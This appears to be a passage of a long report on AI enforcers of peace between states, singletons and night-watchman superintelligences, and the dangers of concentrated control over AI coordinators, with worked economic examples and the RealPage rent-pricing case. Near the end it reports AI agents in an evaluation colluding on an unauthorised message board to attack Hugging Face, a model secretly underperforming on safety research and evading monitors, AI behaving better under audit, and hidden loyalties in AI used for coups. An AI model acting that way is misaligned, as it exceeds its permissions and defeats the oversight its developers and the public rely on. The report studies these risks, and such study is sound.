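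German leaders had a similar worry about Russia in 1914. Russia could have promised to show restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had little reason to keep that promise. Fearon does not think this worry caused the war by itself, but it probably made Germany more willing to risk one. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

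*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that, in general, war follows if the increase in what one side could get by fighting is greater than what both sides together would save by keeping the peace. In the example, the increase is $2.07 billion and the saving is $1 billion. For patient states with a long future ahead, a shift in one side's chance of winning from 40% to 70% leads to war if fighting would destroy less than about 23% of the prize.

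The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning grew by only three percentage points a year, it could credibly offer its rival up to $6.5 billion, which is more than the rival could expect from war.

Powerful AI might cause a large and sudden shift in power. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss what would happen if the United States seemed likely to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way on everything and to keep doing so. They think this may not be possible, but other countries might attack out of fear of it. Ordinary promises would do little to reassure them. A penalty for breaking them that looks large today could seem trivial after years of AI-driven growth, and a country's leaders, or their aims, may change once they have so much power.

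### The argument for an AI enforcer

The case for giving an AI control of weapons has four premises:

1. Rival states stay armed because nobody can hold them to a promise to disarm.
2. Engineers could build an AI that follows fixed rules and, unlike a government, keeps to them indefinitely.
3. Both sides could inspect this AI well enough to trust it.
4. The deal only has to be better than the alternative, which might be war or falling hopelessly behind a rival within months.

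If all four are true, each state gains by handing over its military power in return for a share that the AI protects. AI systems could negotiate the details for leaders. A small agreement might also lead to larger ones, because states that no longer feared each other on one front would have reason to disarm on others.

The first premise is the strongest, since it follows from the work of Fearon and Powell. States have also solved the problem by creating an authority above themselves. The American states gave a federal government control of an army, and members of the European Union gave up some of their sovereignty. But no group of rival great powers has handed over its main weapons, and the American states still fought the Civil War.

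An enforcer could prevent a war without being invincible. In the river example, the rising state will keep to the 60–40 split as long as a war would bring it no more than the $3.6 billion it is still due under the split. The enforcer could meet this condition by giving the victim enough help to cut the rising state's chance of winning from 70% to about 44%.

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because the rising state may prefer to wait. If it signs nothing and its rival does not attack, the rising state can keep its 40% this year and get at least $5.67 billion later, for a total of $6.07 billion. The best deal that its rival would accept instead of war gives the rising state only $4.6 billion, so it should sign only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 60%. A nuclear war would be much worse than the loss in this example, so a smaller chance might be enough to justify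 signing.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that a preventive war over advanced AI is unlikely in absolute terms. If the leading state agrees, it has little reason to give up its weapons. The argument for an enforcer is therefore strongest when both sides are about equally likely to win the race, or when the leader is very afraid of an attack.

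### How two rivals could check the same AI

Supporters of the third premise suggest that rivals could train a new AI together, inspect each other's models, or share custody of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Each method would have to establish something different:

| Method | What the two sides would have to establish | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training a successor together | Neither side has tampered with the data, code or chips | The AI learns a different goal from the one both sides intended |
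| Inspecting each other's models | The weights reveal what the AI would do in a crisis it has never faced | A state that has studied the weights finds a way to fool the AI |
| Sharing custody | Neither side can run or change the AI alone, and the weapons obey no other copy | Both sides securely guard an AI that behaves badly |

These methods would work better together. Without shared custody, one side could alter the finished model even if both had trained it. Without inspection, shared custody would protect a model that nobody understood. All three methods also depend on equipment that someone has to check, since one side could, for example, plant a flaw in the inspection software.

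Researchers cannot yet read a model's weights and reliably predict its behaviour. AI capabilities are also hard to measure, as Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* So even a state that trusted the enforcer's intentions might be unsure whether the enforcer was strong enough to protect it.

Supporters reply that the evidence only has to be good enough. In the river example, suppose each state fears there is a chance r that the enforcer secretly serves the other side, in which case that state would get nothing. The rival prefers the 60–40 deal to war when 6(1 − r) is at least 5.4, and the rising state prefers it when 4(1 − r) is at least 3.6. Both conditions hold if r is no more than 10%.

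That 10% is also the share of the river's value that a war would destroy. The two numbers always match when each side's share of the river equals its chance of winning. States that face a more destructive war can therefore accept more doubt about the enforcer. They also need an enforcer less, because in Powell's model no shift in power makes war unavoidable if fighting would destroy at least half the prize. An enforcer is most useful when states expect war to destroy little, which is also when the inspection must leave the least doubt about the enforcer.

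### From the singleton to the night watchman

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an earlier version of the idea of a single authority above all states in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). He defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything).

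A singleton could leave people to run their own daily lives. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so subtly that people would hardly notice it. The main attraction of a singleton is that it could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states cannot. In 2005, Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form eventually, but he did not assume it would be good.

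In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman (2025) proposes a superintelligence with a narrow role. The name comes from the "night-watchman state", an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised, in which government does little beyond protecting people from violence and theft. Neyman's watchman would stop invasions and large biological attacks but leave ordinary crime to governments. For example, if Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

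The major powers would first agree on a written list of duties, then watch the training closely enough to confirm that the AI had learned those duties and contained no hidden instructions. People could decide later whether to have a world government and how to divide resources in space. Neyman assumes that researchers have largely solved the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend, so the proposal does not cover how to build a trustworthy AI.

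With all the powers proposed for it, the watchman would no longer resemble Nozick's minimal state. It would have to prevent anyone from building a rival superintelligence, which means inspecting advanced AI projects everywhere. Neyman also wants it to block early claims to space and stop countries from using extortion in negotiations. The watchman could also improve itself and earn money in the world economy.

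Even keeping the peace requires political judgement. Neyman accepts that China might agree only if the rules made an exception for Taiwan. A reader of the proposal asked what the watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, or if a state began killing an ethnic group that then tried to secede. For unclear cases, Neyman suggests a court-like panel, or instructing the watchman to simulate what such a panel would decide. A simulated panel would be faster, but countries that lost a case would also have to trust the simulation.

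### Dividing control among states

Rivals that do not trust a single AI to enforce their agreements could use two. Neyman suggests that a Chinese watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while an American one oversees everyone else. But if the American watchman tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one tried to block that intervention, the original conflict would return with more powerful weapons. Another option is to split one watchman into separate systems, one to decide what to do, one to check that the action is within the rules, and one to carry it out. This makes a single error less dangerous, as long as the systems do not all share the same flaw.

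States could also keep control themselves and agree not to build a superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence too early, has drafted such a treaty, described in its *Summary* (2026). The treaty would ban any AI training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and cover computer clusters as small as 16 high-end AI chips. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent and approve inspections of suspected violations.

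No AI would hold weapons under this treaty, so nobody would have to trust an AI. But the council could act only when both countries agreed. If the unanimity rule applies to inspections, the country under suspicion could block them.

A lower voting threshold would avoid the deadlock that a unanimity rule makes too easy. For example, states could concentrate most advanced chips in a few data centres and let any 30% of member states switch them off. No great power could then protect a dangerous project alone, but a minority could more easily punish a country that had done nothing wrong, or threaten a shutdown to win concessions on something else.

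*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a weaker device that leaves each country in charge of its own forces. States would design their AI agents to follow instructions except when doing so would break a particular treaty. In the river example, this could be enough if the rising state's chance of winning fell from 70% to 44% without the agents' help. The rival would still need to know that the rising state had no other agents in reserve, and it would need enough people to notice if the rising state retrained its existing ones.

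Patell and Guest consider similar measures for a single country, such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules its AI follows. They think it would be hard to reassure a rival this way if the rival was certain the United States would gain overwhelming power. It is easier to reassure a rival that doubts that this power is possible or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries.

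### The danger of the transition

An AI enforcer might prevent war once it exists, but building one could provoke a war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* analyzes one argument for how this could happen. In this argument, China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, so it would sabotage American projects, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. An American enforcer could set off the same chain of events if China did not believe it was neutral.

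Building the enforcing AI jointly would reassure China, but perhaps not Russia, India or anyone else outside the project. The partners could also cheat by secretly keeping their best researchers on their own programmes. Burdette and Demelash think a country is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop another country from gaining one. On that view, joint control would have to begin before any country had a monopoly.

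Supporters can reply that states could hand over power in steps too small to justify an attack. Powell's condition supports this, since gradual shifts are less dangerous than sudden ones. An enforcer that only has to tip the balance between two states could start with a modest force, but a night watchman that must defeat any possible rival cannot, because at some point it has to become stronger than the strongest army.

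Governments have barely started on much smaller steps. In 2026 the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, proposed an agenda for talks with China that included an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems and a date for a working group to meet. Each government could use these measures to see whether the other keeps small promises about AI before agreeing to larger ones, although the measures would not restrain either country by force.

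The enforcer could also be a rising power. Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to humans and AI systems whose goals conflict, and finds that rapid growth in AI capabilities would make promises between them hard to believe. Neyman's watchman is supposed to keep improving itself. If its goals differed from ours, humanity would be in the position of the declining state, with no outside enforcer to hold the watchman to its promises. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities, but a capped watchman might eventually fail to stop a rival that ignored the cap.

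### Whether the peace would have to be permanent

A settlement that prevents war can still be unfair. The 60–40 split of the river depends only on who would win a war this year. It would be the same even if 90% of the people who drink from it lived in the rising state. Countries too weak to threaten anyone might get nothing. If military AI systems were loyal to leaders rather than to their countries, a few leaders could divide the world among themselves and have the enforcer protect the result.

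Neyman proposes settling only the peace now and leaving the division of resources for later. But a ban on war would also affect those later negotiations. Another reader of the proposal pointed out that war is now the last resort when talks fail, so much would depend on what replaced it. On Earth, countries might keep what they have, which would favour those that have the most. Nobody owns the resources of space yet, so there is no obvious default for dividing them.

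Mistakes would also be harder to undo. Today a badly run state may lose people to its neighbours, copy their successes or fall behind. Bostrom warns that these protections would not exist under a bad singleton, because "all the eggs are in one basket." Good surveillance could make such a singleton permanently stable.

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, extends the idea to colonies around other stars, each with its own watchman, and calls this a "lock-in event". Rules that are too hard to change could stop moral progress, but loosening them too much could let someone remove the protections. Forethought expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably stay within a narrow set of rules, and would probably oppose the plan without such guarantees.

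Giving the colonies different watchmen would reduce the risk that one bug disables them all, but increase the risk that at least one watchman is flawed. If each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of 20 designs is flawed is about 18%. A single shared design has only a 1% chance, but its failure would affect every colony. Different designs are therefore safer if each failure stays local, but more dangerous if one failed colony could destroy the others.

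Neyman would let the major powers change the watchman's duties or retire it by consensus. The rules would not name those powers, because today's major powers may not matter in a century. But any country that benefited from the original deal could veto a change as long as it remained a major power.

An expiry date would be a stronger safeguard, and solving the commitment problem does not always require permanent enforcement. In the river example, four years would be enough. Suppose the enforcer guarantees the rival the whole river for four years, and the two states then negotiate without the enforcer. Even if the rising state drives the hardest possible bargain, the rival gets $4 billion and then $1.62 billion. That total of $5.62 billion is more than the $5.4 billion it could expect from attacking now. The rising state also does better than it would in a war.

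This works because the rival receives enough while the enforcer is in place to make up for being weaker afterwards. But no early payment can compensate a country that expects the stronger side to destroy it when the protection ends. It would need protection until the balance of power changed again, for example because it had caught up in AI. Patell and Guest similarly argue that promises of restraint may only have to last until then. States could therefore renew an enforcer's powers for a few years at a time, but they would have to agree on each renewal well before the old term ran out, or the weaker side would again have a reason to strike first.

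## Who controls the coordinator, and what happens when it fails

An expiry date works only if whoever controls the enforcer honours it. Coordinators without weapons raise the same worry. Control is concentrated when a few people, one organisation or one AI system can direct the coordinator without effective checks. A ruler could use that control to hurt people, and private firms could use a shared system against their customers. The AI could also fail without its well-meaning owners noticing.

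### The Ukrainian famine as a planning case

Soviet planners struggled to balance coal and steel partly because they lacked good data. The famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s had a different cause. Acemoglu argues in Project Syndicate that Stalin did not lack information and took the grain for political reasons, which may have included a desire to devastate Ukraine. Some historians give more weight to mistakes, such as inflated harvest estimates. But the state kept collecting grain after reports of starvation had reached Moscow, so better estimates alone would probably not have prevented the famine.

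Better information can even make things worse. Suppose a village harvests 100 tons of grain, needs 60 to survive the winter and hides 20. The ruler believes the harvest was 80 tons and takes 40, which leaves the village the 60 it needs. If an AI finds the hidden grain, the ruler can take that too, and people starve. Hiding supplies made Soviet plans less efficient, but it can also protect people from a planner who means them harm, and sensors that stop people from lying to a coordinator remove this protection.

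### When a ruler needs fewer people

Even Stalin needed thousands of people to search barns and guard the grain. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could let a ruler do without this kind of cooperation. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey no one else. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty before selling them to the government or the army, or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself.

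Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people to carry it out, and each has a 2% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The order succeeds about 13% of the time. If AI that always obeys replaces 90 of them, the order succeeds about 82% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers often wait to see what others do, but the example shows how much a ruler's dependence on other people can protect against illegal orders.

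AI could also strengthen this protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and a well-trained system might refuse more reliably than a frightened official. It would be hard to verify, however, that nobody had secretly removed the training.

Fewer people might run ordinary organisations too. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) compares people who could work from home during the pandemic, whom he calls networkers, with those who had to look after things in person. Networkers include many who guide decisions in companies and governments. They receive information through a computer and send other information back, which is the kind of work AI can learn. In the 19th century, motors replaced muscles, but the telegraph and other electrical devices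 made human brains more useful. Myerson thinks this helped create a large, educated middle class and may have helped democracy spread.

Myerson fears that AI will reverse the process by making administration cheaper, so that fewer people direct larger organisations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model also predicts larger firms, but Myerson is more concerned about politics. He argues that societies need to strengthen the local foundations of their political institutions. He would also consider taxing AI to pay for education, because people may otherwise have less reason to develop their own skills.

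*Local agency costs of political centralization* (Myerson, 2021), an earlier model, helps explain why local institutions matter. In the model, an autocrat appoints officials to run local services. Suppose an official steals $100 meant for repairing canals and gives $30 of it to the ruler. The residents lose crops worth $300, but the ruler loses only $20 in tax. The ruler is $10 better off and keeps an official the residents would have dismissed. If AI-run companies paid most of the country's taxes and farmers very little, the ruler might lose only $2 in tax from the broken canals. The residents therefore need some power of their own to punish the official.

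Myerson describes all predictions about AI's social effects as informed speculation, and Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi dispute the premise. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even artificial general intelligence would not make a truly "post-human bureaucracy" possible. If they are right, rulers will still need people who can refuse orders.

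### How shared software raised rents

A coordinator can harm the public without help from a government. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), landlords used its products for at least 10% of all rental homes in the United States, and for almost one in four of those in buildings with five or more homes.

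Pricing software can help a landlord respond to market changes. But RealPage's software used confidential data from landlords who were supposed to be competing, and the government alleged that it helped them act like one large landlord.

Suppose two landlords own similar buildings. For every $10 that one of them adds to the rent, that landlord loses one tenant, and for every $50 that the other adds, the first gains one. Leaving out running costs, this table shows each landlord's monthly income:

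| How the landlords set rents | First landlord | Second landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 100 flats at $1,000 = $100,000 | 100 flats at $1,000 = $100,000 |
| Software maximises their joint income | 90 flats at $1,125 = $101,250 | 90 flats at $1,125 = $101,250 |
| The first landlord rejects the software's advice | 100 flats at $1,025 = $102,500 | 88 flats at $1,125 = $99,000 |

When the landlords follow the software, each earns only $1,250 more, but the remaining tenants in each building pay $11,250 more and another ten flats stand empty. The arrangement is fragile because, as the last row shows, each landlord would earn more by charging less while the other kept to the higher rent. The software therefore works as a price-fixing scheme only if landlords usually accept its recommendations.

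The government's complaint alleged that RealPage made it hard for landlords to reject its software's recommendations. The complaint said RealPage urged landlords to let the software accept recommendations automatically, and those who refused one had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan. They often also had to talk to a RealPage adviser, who could "stop property managers from acting on emotions", according to PBS's *Justice Department accuses real estate software company RealPage of scheme*. One landlord said the product used other subscribers' data and called that "classic price fixing". RealPage said landlords were free to reject its advice.

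### What the software cost renters

The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination added an average of $70 a month, or 4%, to rents in buildings that used the software, and more than $100 in six large cities. It put the total for 2023 at $3.8 billion, not counting rent increases by other landlords in response. To get these figures, the Council estimated how easily renters could go elsewhere, then compared the rents that would maximise landlords' joint profits with those that competing landlords would choose.

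This method assumes that landlords were coordinating, and the Council had data only for whole cities, not individual buildings. A RealPage spokeswoman called the report "riddled with flawed assumptions", according to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025).

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) provides better evidence, using rents and occupancy for individual buildings from 2005 to 2019. Landlords who adopted pricing software charged less in downturns and more in recoveries, which suggests that the software did make them more responsive to market conditions. But a statistical test also favoured the explanation that landlords using the same software were maximising their joint profits. The paper estimates the cost at $25 a month for each of 4.2 million homes, or about $1.3 billion a year.

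Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim from the same month give a figure of $53 instead, so the size of the effect is still uncertain. The slides also report that the test found coordination among landlords who used the same software, but not between those who used different software. One would expect this pattern if the software caused the coordination, though Calder-Wang and Kim warn that it is "not forensic evidence of collusion".

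Sharing information can also change rents without collusion, because a landlord who learns that demand is strong may raise the rent independently. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are trying to separate this effect from that of collusion. The distinction matters for a public coordinator because, if most of the harm came from collusion, it could pool data safely as long as it did not maximise the sellers' profits.

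### The lawsuits against RealPage

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. The federal government settled in November 2025 without requiring RealPage to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Rico, 2025), and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage's software can no longer use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. According to the Justice Department, RealPage may train its models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old, and must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting*, 2025).

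Renters brought their own cases against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. In October 2026 a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover seven years, but the total equals about five weeks of the extra rent in the Council's estimate, or three and a half months by Calder-Wang and Kim's lower figure. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and according to Angeion Group's official website, the court has not decided who was right.

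Critics attack the government's settlement from both sides. One critic says in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* that it gives a "green light" to algorithmic price-fixing. Abbott (2025) fears in *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements* that such lawsuits will discourage companies from using helpful software. Researchers could test both claims by tracking rents in the affected buildings. If the software can still keep rents high with year-old data, the settlement was too weak. If rents become slower to fall in downturns, the settlement may have removed something useful.

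### When every town makes the same mistake

A coordinator can also do great harm when everyone in charge means well. Suppose ten towns each run their own water system, and each system has a 5% chance of failing in a dry year. The towns keep enough spare water to rescue two of them. If the failures are independent, three or more towns fail in only about 1.2% of dry years. If one AI runs all ten systems and has a 5% chance of a fault that stops them all, the average number of failures is the same, but in 5% of dry years every town fails at once and none can help the others.

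Separate systems provide this protection only if their faults are independent. If each town buys its AI from a different company but half of the risk comes from a model they all share, the chance of three or more failures is about 2.7%. Before the cold snap of 2014, PJM mistakenly assumed that its power plants would fail independently.

Engineers can test a single system more thoroughly than ten different ones, and when they repair a fault, every town benefits. This makes a single system attractive for problems that appear often and do little damage each time. Ten different systems are safer for rare disasters, because a delay in noticing the first failure could be fatal.

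Backup systems do not help if they take part in the failure. In August 2026, METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They had gone well beyond their instructions and, despite their number, did not act as independent checks.

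AI can also do less than people ask of it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone, and that its monitors mostly missed this. A coordinator that did the same would be hard to catch, because people would notice if the taps ran dry but not if the AI could have divided the water better. Neither case involved allocating resources, so they show that such failures can happen, but not how often a coordinator would have them.

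### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if nobody seizes it and each AI system does what its owner wants. Employers need workers, companies need customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence even where they have few formal rights. As AI takes over more of the work, organisations have less reason to care about what people want.

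People could gradually lose control of the coordinator through steps that may each be sensible. On our river, the council might first ask the AI for advice, then let it run the gates at night, and later stop training people to run them. The council's right to switch the AI off would then mean little, because few people could run the gates without it. Losses of human control in different areas could also reinforce each other. For example, companies that no longer needed many workers might use their profits to lobby for weaker labour laws.

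The historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly warns that people may stop understanding finance, politics and science because the systems that run them have become too complicated (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

One reply is that people can keep power without being economically necessary. Pensioners do not work, but politicians compete for their votes, and citizens could own shares in the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property rights depend on institutions that may stop needing people. Oil-rich countries are a rough comparison, since their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing citizens. Some give citizens generous benefits but little political power. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Its example suggests that strong institutions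 can survive such a change if they are already in place.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have begun to argue publicly about how much authority people should hand to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, keeping people in charge would cause avoidable deaths. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer if statistics show they are safer.

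Mills cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using standards "derived from human values". Such a system would be an AI coordinator in the full sense. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that he had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

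Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, said it is very common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, although not all of them welcome it.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. In his view, the Axios report had confused an AI that governs society with one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Castro noted that Axios stood by its report. According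 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic, but pointed to other essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight.

Altman and Amodei now both say that people should stay in control, and both their companies build systems that do more and more work alone. The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful but hard to apply to allocation. An AI that opens the gates to deliver the 40–80 split the towns chose is completing a task, but an AI that chooses between 40–80 and 80–40 is governing. An engineer who sets the weights in the AI's reward may make the same choice without anyone else noticing, so the towns would have to see and approve those weights to stay in charge.

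### Whether markets and rivalry are safer

Defenders of a public coordinator can point out that markets concentrate power too. The landlords who used RealPage were private companies in a market economy, and nobody had voted to let them act together. The AI industry is also concentrated. Nvidia made about 92% of the specialised chips used for training AI in 2025, according to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025). Frey adds that large companies can protect their position by lobbying for rules that favour them, or by using contracts that stop employees from joining competitors.

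A public coordinator with open rules, like a grid operator, may be easier to hold to account than a private monopoly. But accountability depends on whether somebody outside the coordinator has the power to stop it. Tenants could sue RealPage, a private company, in courts it did not control, while Ukrainian farmers had no such court in which to challenge Stalin. Such a check is harder to arrange when the coordinator controls most of the economy.

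AI could also spread power by giving a small firm or a town council expertise that only large organisations can now afford. This depends on whether many people can have capable AI of their own or must rent it from a few companies that can change the terms.

Having many AI developers would reduce the danger of one group gaining control, but competition may lead them all to test their models less than they would like. A company that spends an extra three months testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Companies could agree to slow down together, but ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that they disagreed about this in September 2026. Because such an agreement would be between competitors, regulators would have to check that it reduced danger rather than kept prices high.

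Fear of concentrated control could speed up the race to gain it. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that leaders who take the risk seriously may try to make sure their own side gains control first. Myerson thinks people could encourage higher safety standards even without formal regulation. The countries that adopt AI first have the greatest need for caution, according to Myerson, but they also have the most to lose by waiting.

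### What is known about the safeguards

Dividing control is the oldest safeguard. Suppose five officials must approve any major change to the coordinator. Each has a 10% chance of supporting a harmful order and a 10% chance of refusing a necessary one, independently of the others. The number of approvals needed then matters a great deal:

| Approvals needed | Chance that a harmful order passes | Chance that a necessary order fails |
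|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three approvals does well on both counts, but only if the officials are independent. If one president appoints all five, the real risk may be close to 10% whatever the rule. Countries have long experience of dividing power among people, but much less of dividing it when AI does most of the work. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some advanced AI systems already act as centres of power, not only as tools of existing institutions. If so, the AI's tasks should be divided as well as the officials' control. If one AI calculated the shares, kept the records and imposed the penalties, an error or a hidden loyalty would affect all three tasks.

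Audits work well when the auditor knows what a correct decision looks like. An auditor has to check about 3,000 randomly chosen decisions to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one in 1,000. A computer can do this easily if the fault is obvious, such as sending more water than a canal can hold. No number of checks is enough if the auditor cannot tell a good decision from a bad one, or if the AI behaves better when it detects an audit. OpenAI's trouble noticing its own model's poor work suggests this is a practical problem. Auditors also need access, as the private team found when it spent six months reconstructing PJM's model.

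The value of an appeal depends on how easy it is to use. RealPage's landlords could refuse a recommendation, but having to fill out a form and talk to an adviser discouraged them. The food banks' fairness committee never met, perhaps because the food banks had few complaints or because they didn't think complaining would help. A coordinator should therefore publish how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often they win. Someone other than the coordinator must decide the appeals and be able to deliver the water or food in time if the coordinator was wrong.

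Being able to leave protects people only if they have somewhere to go. A food bank that refuses a truckload still has local donors, while a renter in a city where many landlords use the same software may have little choice. A right to leave can also make sharing harder. Under the split that is best for the worse-off town, the upper town gets water worth $4,800. If it could leave and keep all its inflow, it would have water worth $5,000, so it would leave unless somebody paid it to stay. A right to leave therefore gives the most protection to those who already own enough to manage alone, and others need the remaining safeguards more.

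With an expiry date, a coordinator's mandate ends unless a majority votes to renew it, so removing the coordinator doesn't require a majority to act. This helps only if lawmakers take the renewal decision seriously. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act and renewed them repeatedly before some lapsed in 2020. Lawmakers would almost automatically renew a coordinator that nobody could replace. To remain able to do without it, the towns on the river could run the gates by hand for a week every year and see whether they still know how.
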